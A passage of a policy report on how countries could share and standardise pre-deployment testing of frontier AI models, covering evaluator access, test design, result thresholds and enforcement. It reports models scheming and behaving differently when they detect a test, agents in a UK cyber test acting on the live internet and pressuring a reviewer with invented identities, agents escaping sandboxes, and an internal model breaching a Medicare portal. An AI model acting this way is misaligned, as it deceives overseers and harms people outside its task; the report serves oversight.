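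Sharing reviews of pesticides through harmonised reports saved about €2.2 million a year, roughly a ninetieth of the saving from avoiding repeat tests. Pesticide studies cost millions, while a review mainly takes up government scientists' time. Sharing reviews could save relatively more for AI, where people who can interpret a difficult evaluation are scarce.

These savings were possible because many countries already required companies to submit safety data. Few countries require any tests of frontier models, so mutual acceptance would save developers little at first. It would mainly benefit governments that could not otherwise afford to examine a model.

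The Access Consortium has helped its members share scarce reviewers, but it has grown slowly. It began in 2007 with four medicines regulators, and a fifth, Britain's, started sharing work only in 2021 (TGA's *Australia-Canada-Singapore-Switzerland-United Kingdom (Access) Consortium*). The first medicines approved by all five were asciminib, for leukaemia, and faricimab, for eye disease (TGA's *International work-sharing*). In March 2026 the heads of the five agencies still listed better work-sharing as a priority for the year (Maestro Database's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing*, 2026).

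The vehicle agreement has also been slow to cover complete vehicles. For decades, members recognised approvals only of parts and systems. The revision that laid the basis for approving whole vehicles took effect on 14 September 2017, 59 years after the original agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*. Even so, a country applying the whole-vehicle regulation is only required to accept approvals at the regulation's strictest level. AI institutes have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their methods for testing models are more advanced than those for testing complete products.

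### Where AI models differ

A vehicle approval is useful abroad because the manufacturer keeps making the same part. An AI developer, however, can retrain a model, alter its instructions or give it new tools after a test, all under the same model name. Requiring developers to report changes would help, but regulators would still find it hard to tell which changes matter. Even the Network's testers found that some settings mattered much less than they had expected. For many changes, the only way to find out would be to repeat the tests.

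Models are easier to check than lorry parts in one respect, because exact copies of a model's weights are identical, whereas factory products vary slightly and inspectors must keep sampling them. An inspector with enough access could confirm that the weights in use are the ones the evaluator tested. The instructions, filters and tools around the model would need separate checks.

AI testers would find it harder to copy the way other regulators publish their tests. A chemical's toxicity does not change when its manufacturer reads the test guideline, but a model can score higher because its training data included the questions. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Vehicle regulators have had a similar problem. They approved some Volkswagen diesel cars on the basis of official emissions tests, but in 2015 the company admitted that the cars' software was designed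 to detect those tests and reduce pollution only during testing.

Evaluators can keep their questions secret and replace them often, but secrecy makes it harder for another government to accept the results, because it cannot judge an answer properly without seeing the question. Partners would have to share the questions confidentially or let one another rerun part of the test.

Regulators can also compare a new chemical with many similar ones, and can sometimes predict its test results from a related substance or a computer model. Such predictions save an average of about €20,500 per new substance. The OECD counted about 332 new industrial chemicals a year across its three main regions, whereas AI evaluators have only a few frontier models to compare at any time, and a model may behave differently from closely related ones.

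The OECD's system works well for eleven new pesticides a year, so the small number of frontier models is not an obstacle in itself. A group of countries might be able to test every one. But evaluators lack a long record of how test scores relate to harm in the real world. Toxicologists have decades of such evidence, while nobody yet knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score on a cyber test rises from 40% to 60%.

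Finally, Common Criteria participants reduced the level at which they would recognise one another's certificates, despite having an established standard and years of experience. AI institutes have less reason to be confident in one another's tests, because the methods for measuring AI are still immature, as the Network's exercises showed.

### Which features would still work?

The OECD's separation of data from decisions would transfer best to AI testing. Countries have to agree on how to run a test but not on how much risk to accept, which helps because institutes already apply different thresholds. Australia could accept British test records and still impose stricter conditions than Britain, but the British institute would have to share its complete records.

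AI testing could also adopt the rule that a country must have its testers inspected before others have to accept their data. But national inspectors would be checking colleagues in the same government, so it would be more convincing if other countries did the assessment, as they do under the Common Criteria. A country without an AI institute could still receive results, much as Cyprus accepts IT certificates.

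Governments could also limit recognition to the tests they understand best, which for now are capability tests with clear answers. But this would leave out some of the most serious dangers at first. Countries would have to keep testing for those themselves, or share the work without promising to accept the result.

The Access Consortium's division of labour suits that second task if the developer gives several institutes the same material and a second institute checks each review. The institutes would not need a new treaty or a common level of acceptable risk, so they could start with any developer that agreed to take part.

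Countries could copy the vehicle agreement's duty to warn everyone about a fault and its right to suspend sales while the fault is being fixed. They would need much shorter deadlines, because an approval that stayed valid for three months after someone found a fault might not expire until the AI model had been replaced. The agreement's procedure for new technology could also help when a model has an ability that existing tests do not cover.

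Countries should not yet automatically accept one another's approvals of frontier AI models. Vehicle regulators can accept one another's approvals because a part has a fixed design, the regulation defines what counts as a pass, and another laboratory can repeat the test. No frontier model currently meets all three conditions.

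## How could a group of countries set a common testing standard?

A government can rely on another country's test records only if it knows how the testers produced them. Chemicals regulators solved this problem by adopting common test guidelines, but nobody has written an equivalent for frontier models. The Network's guidance explains how to run automated capability tests, but leaves governments to decide which models to test, who may inspect their internals, and what to do after a bad result.

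### Which models to test

The simplest trigger for testing is the amount of computing power used in training. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Schwab and colleagues, and South Korea uses the same figure. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so institutes would have time to prepare. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because two versions of a model trained with similar amounts of it can have different capabilities.

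Measured capability is closer than computing power to what governments care about, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it meets a capability threshold. The group could therefore use computing power to decide which developers must notify the institutes, and a short screening test to decide which models need a full evaluation. It could also let regulators add a smaller model that did unexpectedly well.

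Another option is to assess companies instead of individual models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Developers also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. The group of countries would need reviews like this as well as tests before each release, because these reviews could cover internal models such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

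### Which dangers to cover

Most lists of severe AI dangers overlap. Leaders and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris on 9 November 2026. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable. According to The Decoder, he no longer thinks the transparency bills Anthropic backed in several American states are enough. He wants mandatory third-party tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

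Automated research is the most contentious of these to include in a common standard, because it is not a harm in itself and testers would have to look closely at a developer's internal work to measure it. But it could make new dangers appear faster than institutes can revise their tests.

Many governments will also want tests for fraud or for failures in their own languages. The group could agree on a core set of compulsory tests and let each country add others, much as countries choose which UN vehicle regulations to apply. Cyber tests are the best place to start, because it is usually easy to tell whether a model has succeeded and several institutes have already run them together.

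### How hard to try, and with which questions

The number of tokens an agent may use in each attempt limits how long it can keep working, so it partly determines how much of a model's ability a test reveals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tasks so that it can compare models over time, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Results under the cap understate what recent models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

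For its larger attack simulations, the UK institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. When Network members doubled their 2.5-million-token limit in 2025, they gained almost nothing, but they were testing weaker models. A limit based on that experience would now be much too low. The group could keep a small fixed budget for comparing models and use a larger one for safety decisions. Testers would raise the larger budget until more tokens stopped producing more successes. If their money ran out first, they would report that the score was still rising.

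The group must also choose between public questions, which scientists in any country can check, and secret ones, which are less likely to end up in training data. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the scored questions secret, and let at least one partner inspect them. Secrecy is difficult when a model runs on the developer's computers, because the questions pass through them. Either developers would have to agree not to keep the questions or train on them, or the institutes would have to run the model elsewhere.

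### Models that recognise a test

Even secret questions are of limited use if the model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines "scheming" as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming in several frontier models and developed a method to reduce it. But models often became more aware of being evaluated, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, and this awareness can suppress scheming without changing the model's underlying aims.

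A bad result in such a test is therefore more informative than a good one. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, and search records of ordinary use for the same behaviour. Searching those records is probably the best check on a good result, but it requires access to the developer's logs.

Evaluators should also be able to return a verdict of "inconclusive". Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The problem extends beyond tests for deception. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

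### Who may test

Anthropic has proposed four conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators would need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, enough access to examine training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

These would be a good basis for accreditation, although Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows how hard the second is to apply. Embedded evaluators work inside the company they assess. Anthropic named Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other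 significant business with the companies they assess.

Limiting testing to government institutes would avoid most conflicts of interest, but these institutes are short of staff, and their ministers may be seeking investment from the companies being tested. The group could accredit both public and private evaluators and choose which one examines each developer. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on a particular client.

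Accreditation should include a security inspection. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. A common standard should also not depend too heavily on one organisation. METR has agreements to assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UK institute planned to have METR review one of the institute's incidents.

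### What access do developers give now?

The UK institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, British staff testing safeguards against biological misuse received unreleased prototypes, internal policies, and versions of models with some protections removed from OpenAI. The two teams met weekly. The institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with fixes, including retraining models.

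Such cooperation can be very useful, but the developer decides when it happens and how far it goes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the finished product was safe.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators broader access in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe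 all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first agreement, announced on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms of Apollo's agreement.

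| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company computers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
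| Staff | Can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from excluded categories | OpenAI approves contacts; Apollo must involve it before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has come closer to what the two companies promised, but its agreement with METR is at the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio need Anthropic's approval to publish.

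Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. Governments could fix both problems by agreeing on a minimum level of access.

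### What more would a group need?

The agreement between Anthropic and METR gives other governments no direct access. Its confidentiality rules prevent even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Norway or Singapore could read METR's published conclusions but would probably not see the evidence behind them.

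The group would need permission to share evidence between approved staff in different countries. It would also need access to the final version of a model, a minimum testing period, and a rule that developers cannot end access because they dislike a finding. To answer questions about training, testers would need to see code and talk to employees privately. METR has said that independent investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

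Secure facilities would make developers more willing to agree. The group has three main options, which it could combine:

- **Testers visit the developer.** The model's weights never leave the company, but the developer controls the building and can observe the work.
- **The developer hosts an isolated copy.** Institutes can work remotely and control the test records, but they still rely on the developer's computers.
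- **An institute holds the weights.** Testers can keep their questions secret and work without the developer's help, but thieves would have another place to steal the model from.

A facility that held a model's weights would need isolated computers, vetted staff, strict limits on copying and a complete record of who had used the model. Building one in every member country would be expensive and raise the risk of theft. Two shared sites would be enough at first, and most tests could use an isolated copy hosted by the developer.

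### How should institutes report results?

The group needs a public report and a confidential record. The public report should include the model version, the token budget, the number of attempts and successes, and a list of what the testers could not examine. Approved staff at other institutes would also receive the confidential record, which would include the transcripts. The group might share the most dangerous biological results with only a few specialists.

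Developers need a chance to correct errors and remove real secrets, but fixed deadlines would stop them from delaying publication indefinitely. Another accredited evaluator could read the full text and settle disputes over redactions.

A common standard needs a rule for how evaluators report evidence from interviews. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim. A common standard should give evaluators at least that right, because readers could otherwise find the missing evidence reassuring.

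### When should a result trigger a duty?

Governments need to know which results call for stronger safeguards or a delay in release. A fixed threshold is predictable, but chance can affect whether a model reaches it. Suppose a model's true success rate at a cyberattack is 40%, and institutes flag any model that succeeds in at least half of its test attempts. They should not flag this model, but they could if it happens to succeed more often than usual during the test.

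If each attempt is independent, an institute that runs the test ten times has a 36.7% chance of seeing five or more successes and flagging the model by mistake. Two institutes disagree when one flags the model and the other does not, which can happen in two ways:

2 × 0.367 × 0.633 ≈ 0.46

Suppose two countries test the same model, and each flags it if at least half of its test attempts produce an unsafe result. If the model's true rate is 40% and each country makes 10 attempts, they would disagree about 46% of the time, even with identical methods and no errors. With 100 attempts each, each country's chance of wrongly flagging the model falls to about 2.7%, and they would disagree only about 5% of the time. More attempts would not help much if the true rate were exactly 50%, because chance would still decide the verdict.

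UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

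Under the illustrative 50% rule, the institute would have flagged only the newer version of Mythos. With ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes, and from about 26% to 88% for six. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version was probably better, because it also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier one could not finish. The institute set no such threshold, and ten attempts were enough to show that an attack was possible.

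A group could save money by running ten attempts first. If the model succeeded at most once or at least nine times, the group would stop there. Otherwise, it would run 100 more and base its verdict on those. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the 100 attempts could use ten billion tokens on a single simulation.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Governments should set a lower threshold where an attacker loses little by failing.

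The duties could increase in stages. An uncertain result would require more tests, and a high score would require stronger safeguards and an independent check that they worked. If the safeguards failed, a regulator with the necessary legal powers would block release until the developer had fixed them. Amodei also wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks.

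### When should the tests change?

An annual review would be too slow for some tests. By May 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all six of the UK institute's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer distinguish it from a better model. The institute's larger simulations lacked active defenders, so success on them did not prove a model could break into a well-protected network. The institute is building harder versions with realistic defences.

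Institutes should also revise tests when experience shows that they miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Under a common standard, developers would have to report such failures to the institutes, which would test other companies' models for the same problem. Institutes would run the old and new tests together for a while so that they could still compare models.

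### Tests that cause harm

The UK institute learned in July 2026 that a cyber test can endanger people outside the laboratory. It had run a challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in ten of the runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute's investigation found no resulting harm, but it said the agents had only narrowly failed in several cases.

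The agents had not escaped, since testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the models' full ability. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified which test networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. But the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, according to its technical report, quoted by Pinsent Masons. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the agent's intended limits.

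Testing in a sealed environment is safer, although Anthropic's agents have got out of some environments that were supposed to be sealed. Cutting off the internet can also make a test less realistic, because human attackers download tools. The UK institute plans to keep some internet access under much finer controls.

These failures suggest seven rules for a common standard:

1. Block internet access by default. Where a test needs it, allow only listed services, and have someone outside the testing team approve the reasons.
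2. Enforce the limits technically as well as stating them in the prompt, because an agent may ignore or misread an instruction.
3. Require extra approval to combine internet access with disabled safeguards.
4. Check before each series that an agent can solve the task within the rules.
5. Watch runs as they happen, with a person or system able to stop them at once. The July activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July.
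6. Keep runs separate. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.
7. Warn affected people, the developer and partner institutes within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. OpenAI heard from the UK institute on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

The last rule matters more when several institutes share a test, because they would share its flaws. If one institute reports an incident, the others should stop using the same set-up until they know the cause. Members would also have to agree who pays if a test in one country damages a computer in another.

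### How could six institutes divide the work?

A permanent group could divide its work much as the Network did in July 2025, when Singapore and the UK each led one strand, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The division below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

| Institute | Main responsibility | Reason | Who reruns a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cyber and biological capabilities | It already has access to some unreleased models | EU AI Office |
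| EU AI Office | A secure facility and requests for developers' documents | It has legal power to demand information and access | Canada |
| Canada | Loss of control and deception | Its testers have experience of separating unsafe behaviour from inability | Australia |
| Australia | New tests based on incidents | It can start with the Medicare breach | United Kingdom |
| Singapore | Fraud, data leaks and complete products | It led similar tests in 2025 | Kenya |
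| Kenya | African languages and local services | It wrote fraud tasks based on M-Pesa | Canada |

No two institutes would check each other, so none could go easy on another in return for the same treatment. The second institute would inspect the EU AI Office's procedures and a sample of its records, where EU confidentiality rules allowed.

They could also share the cost of repeated runs. For a cyber test, the UK might run 40 of the 100 attempts, and the EU AI Office, Canada and Australia 20 each, all with the same settings. Singapore would then build its own version of the test environment and run ten more. If the other four recorded 45 successes in 100 attempts and Singapore none in ten, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the testers would look for a fault in one of the environments.

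The plan's weakest point is its reliance on British access to unreleased models. If the UK lost that access, the group could no longer test cyber and biological capabilities before release. A second institute would need trained staff and its own agreements with developers, even if it seldom used them.

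## How could the group make foreign developers comply?

Six institutes could divide the testing only if developers let them examine the models, which most developers now do voluntarily. Governments have five main ways to press a foreign company that refuses.

| Instrument | Who has the legal power | How fast it acts | What it costs the country using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | Parliaments; in the EU, the Commission can already restrict a model | Years to legislate, then at each release | Businesses and public services may lose the best models |
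| Public procurement | Ministries and agencies, usually under existing rules | At the next tender or renewal | Fewer bidders, and perhaps weaker or dearer systems |
| Fines | A regulator named in law, subject to the courts | Often years, including appeals | Investigators and lawyers, but little economic damage |
| Liability and insurance | Parliaments write the rules and courts award damages | After harm occurs, although insurers can set conditions earlier | Higher prices, and trouble for small firms that cannot get cover |
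| Control of supplies | Export-licensing authorities in the few countries that make key equipment | Months or years | Lost exports and a high risk of retaliation |

### Two proposals to use market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argued for a joint market-access condition in a Project Syndicate commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They think India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could use their combined economic and diplomatic weight to require pre-deployment testing and independent audits before developers can sell in any of these markets. They want middle powers to bring a coordinated safety agenda to the Geneva summit in June 2027. Few countries outside the EU could have a testing law in force by then, but a group could announce the condition at Geneva and set a later start date.

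Macron's plan to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access is looser. He presented it in a video message to the Bridgetown summit in November, according to dpa-AFX. Governments could apply it quickly, because they would only have to check who had signed. But it would change little for OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that have already signed, since the text lets them decide when independent evaluation is "appropriate". It would put more pressure on Google and Meta, which were missing from the lists of signatories published in early November. To make developers accept tests, the group would have to require the test report that LaForge and Orr describe.

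Both proposals assume that countries act together. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser saying that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Canada would have more influence over its own market than over development worldwide, but a developer might still decide that Canadian sales were not worth the trouble of complying.

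Governments could enforce an exclusion fairly well against business customers. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic sells its Claude models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A regulator could order those companies to stop offering an untested model. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over twelve months. Customers that large have lawyers and would mostly obey the exclusion. Individuals could get round it by disguising their location, but they would bring the developer much less money.

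### When would it pay to comply?

To estimate how large the threat would have to be, suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and keeps 40% of it as profit. Testing costs $50 million and delays sales in the market by 30 days. If the developer refuses, the government may exclude it for a year.

| | Group with 25% of revenue | Country with 2% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue in the market | $12.5 billion | $1 billion |
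| Annual profit in the market | $5 billion | $400 million |
| Profit lost during the delay | $411 million | $33 million |
| Cost of testing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total cost of complying | $461 million | $83 million |
| Chance of exclusion above which complying pays | 9.2% | 20.7% |

The last row is the total cost of complying divided by a year's profit in the market. It can also be written as:

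30/365 + testing cost ÷ annual profit in the market

The delay accounts for 8.2 percentage points in both columns, whatever the size of the market. A group with 10% of revenue would need a 10.7% chance of exclusion, hardly more than a group with 25% would need. Once the group is moderately large, recruiting more members would therefore do little to lower the chance it needs. Faster tests would lower it much more. If institutes cut the delay to ten days, the group with 25% would need only a 3.7% chance.

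Small countries gain most from sharing the test. If a country that accounts for 2% of a developer's revenue accepted the report the developer already needed for the group, its own condition would add no testing cost, and the figure would fall from 21% to about 8%.

Anthropic's accounts are a rough check on the assumptions. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so annual revenue of $50 billion is realistic. The assumed margin looks high. The Tribune reports an 8% operating margin for the quarter to June, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted 11% for the following quarter. At 11%, the group would need a 12% chance of exclusion and the small country would need a 54% chance. But operating margins include research and training costs that a developer would still have to pay if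 it lost a market, so the profit at stake on each sale is higher than 11%, though it may be below 40%.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- rivals may win customers during the delay and keep them;
- a bad test result may force the developer to retrain the model or hold it back for months;
- accepting one group's tests may encourage other governments to demand their own;
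- the developer may fear leaks of its secrets more than it minds the cost of testing;
- a test may find a fault that would have cost the developer far more after release.

### What would the group lose?

The most important omission is the harm an exclusion would do to the group. If the group's customers would pay twice what the developer charges, they gain $12.5 billion a year beyond what they pay. If a rival that had passed the tests could give them 80% of that benefit, excluding one developer would cost them $2.5 billion, half of what the developer would lose. If no frontier developer accepted the tests, they could lose the whole $12.5 billion. Few ministers would keep up an exclusion for long with losses that large, and developers would know it.

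*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, treats access to frontier models as necessary for protection from cyberattacks as well as for economic growth. It also says that most middle powers are uninterested in joint regulation and put innovation first. That judgement predates the Call for Control, but governments that signed the Call could still hesitate if a test meant losing a tool that their cyber defenders used.

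Middle powers briefly lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline on 12 June. Within a week, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access for selected countries or companies, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron publicly pleaded for access to the models and promised more money for French AI. His reaction suggests that a group would find it painful to exclude a leading model, even briefly.

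A group could limit the damage by blocking only the new model and leaving older ones on sale. It could also help customers move their work between suppliers. Brookings recommends that middle powers work together to preserve choice and "portability", so that dependence on foreign AI does not become subordination. Both measures would make an exclusion easier to sustain, although blocking only the new model would cost the developer less.

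### Delayed releases in Europe

Companies sometimes respond to conditions they dislike by withholding their products, as European regulators have seen. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023. It released Bard there in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had questioned the company about privacy.

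Other products took longer to reach the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of competition rules, and it brought them to iPhones there in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions directly, but they could still download the text-only versions.

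These disputes concerned privacy and competition, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests. They show that a company may accept a delay of weeks or months, then comply and return, as OpenAI, Google and Apple did. The Llama case is less encouraging because Meta gave the model away and so had little direct revenue to lose by leaving Europeans out.

### Would the tests protect anyone else?

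The EU's data protection law changed products far beyond Europe, partly because companies found it cheaper to rebuild their systems once than to run two versions. Researchers disagree about whether rules on AI models will spread in the same way, and Schwab and colleagues set out both positions.

Christoph (2026) argues that compliance with AI rules is easier to split by market. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere but give European customers a full risk assessment and customers elsewhere much less. The second set of documents costs little because the developer has already paid for the model. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, because reducing their risks may require changes to the model itself. But the EU would have to specify those changes early enough to affect how developers build the model.

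Iradukunda (2025) thinks the EU's Code of Practice will spread beyond Europe, at least among the companies that have signed it. On this account, all the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would cost so much that signatories would use the European version everywhere.

Neither argument holds for every kind of safety measure. If a test leads a developer to retrain a model so that it no longer helps with weapons, the developer will probably sell the retrained model worldwide. But if the developer adds a filter that runs alongside the model instead, it can switch the filter on in France and off in Brazil. The Italian case fits Christoph's view, since OpenAI satisfied the regulator by changing notices and settings around ChatGPT.

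If the group requires a test only before sales in its own markets, a developer can release the untested model elsewhere and use the 30-day delay to fix what the institutes find. The group could avoid this by requiring the test before a model's first release anywhere. A developer that released an untested model elsewhere would then break the condition and could face a longer exclusion.

### Procurement, fines and liability

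Public buyers can act before a parliament passes any new law. A ministry's contract can require the supplier to provide a recent independent test report and to notify the government if its agents break into a public system. Such a contract between OpenAI and the Australian government would have helped in the Medicare case, even though the agent was not part of any service Australia had bought. Contract terms would put less pressure on a developer than a market-wide condition. If public bodies accounted for a tenth of the group's spending in the example above, testing would pay for the developer only if the chance of losing their business exceeded 18%.

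Fines do less harm to the country that imposes them, because its citizens can still use the model. The developer in the example would face a fine of up to $1.5 billion under the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. Skipping the test could save it $461 million, so the fine would deter it only if it had more than about a 31% chance of paying in full. Large cases can also take years. The European Commission opened its investigation of Google's shopping service in 2010, fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. An AI developer would have replaced its model many times in that time. Daily penalties that grow until the developer hands over the model would work better.

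To enforce a fine, a regulator also needs assets it can seize. IANS notes that Anthropic has subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, so courts in some of those places could collect a fine locally. Kenya or Barbados might find no local office or bank account to claim against, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

Liability law gives developers a reason to test by making them pay for harm. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the producer was careless. The rules do not compensate companies or public bodies, so an agency like Services Australia could not use them. Any claim over the Medicare breach would also be worth little because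 the agent apparently did little lasting damage, which suggests that liability would give developers the least incentive to prevent near misses.

Compulsory insurance could act sooner. International treaties make nuclear plant operators liable for accidents regardless of fault and require them to hold insurance or other financial security. If the group did the same for frontier developers, an insurer could demand an independent test before offering cover. But insurers have no long record of AI accidents to set prices from, and none would cover unlimited losses from a catastrophe. Governments would have to cap the insured amount and accept the remaining risk themselves.

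### Control of supplies

Some middle powers make things that frontier developers cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and memory. Forethought discusses a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and in return keep their access to American AI. A group could add independent testing to the terms. Forethought also suggests later enforcing such a deal with a much more extreme measure, kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

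Export controls would be a clumsy way to enforce safety testing. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which make chips for many customers. The Dutch government could not refuse an export licence to punish one AI developer without hurting the chipmaker's other customers. Machines already in factories would keep working, so the developer might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Stopping repairs and spare parts would take effect faster, but would harm just as many customers.

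The decision to withhold supplies would also rest with the few governments that control them. The Netherlands and Japan would bear most of the burden of enforcing a standard that many other countries had agreed, and the United States could retaliate by withholding parts that ASML needs. Control over supplies is more useful for getting Washington to negotiate than for penalising a developer that misses a test.

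### Models that anyone can download

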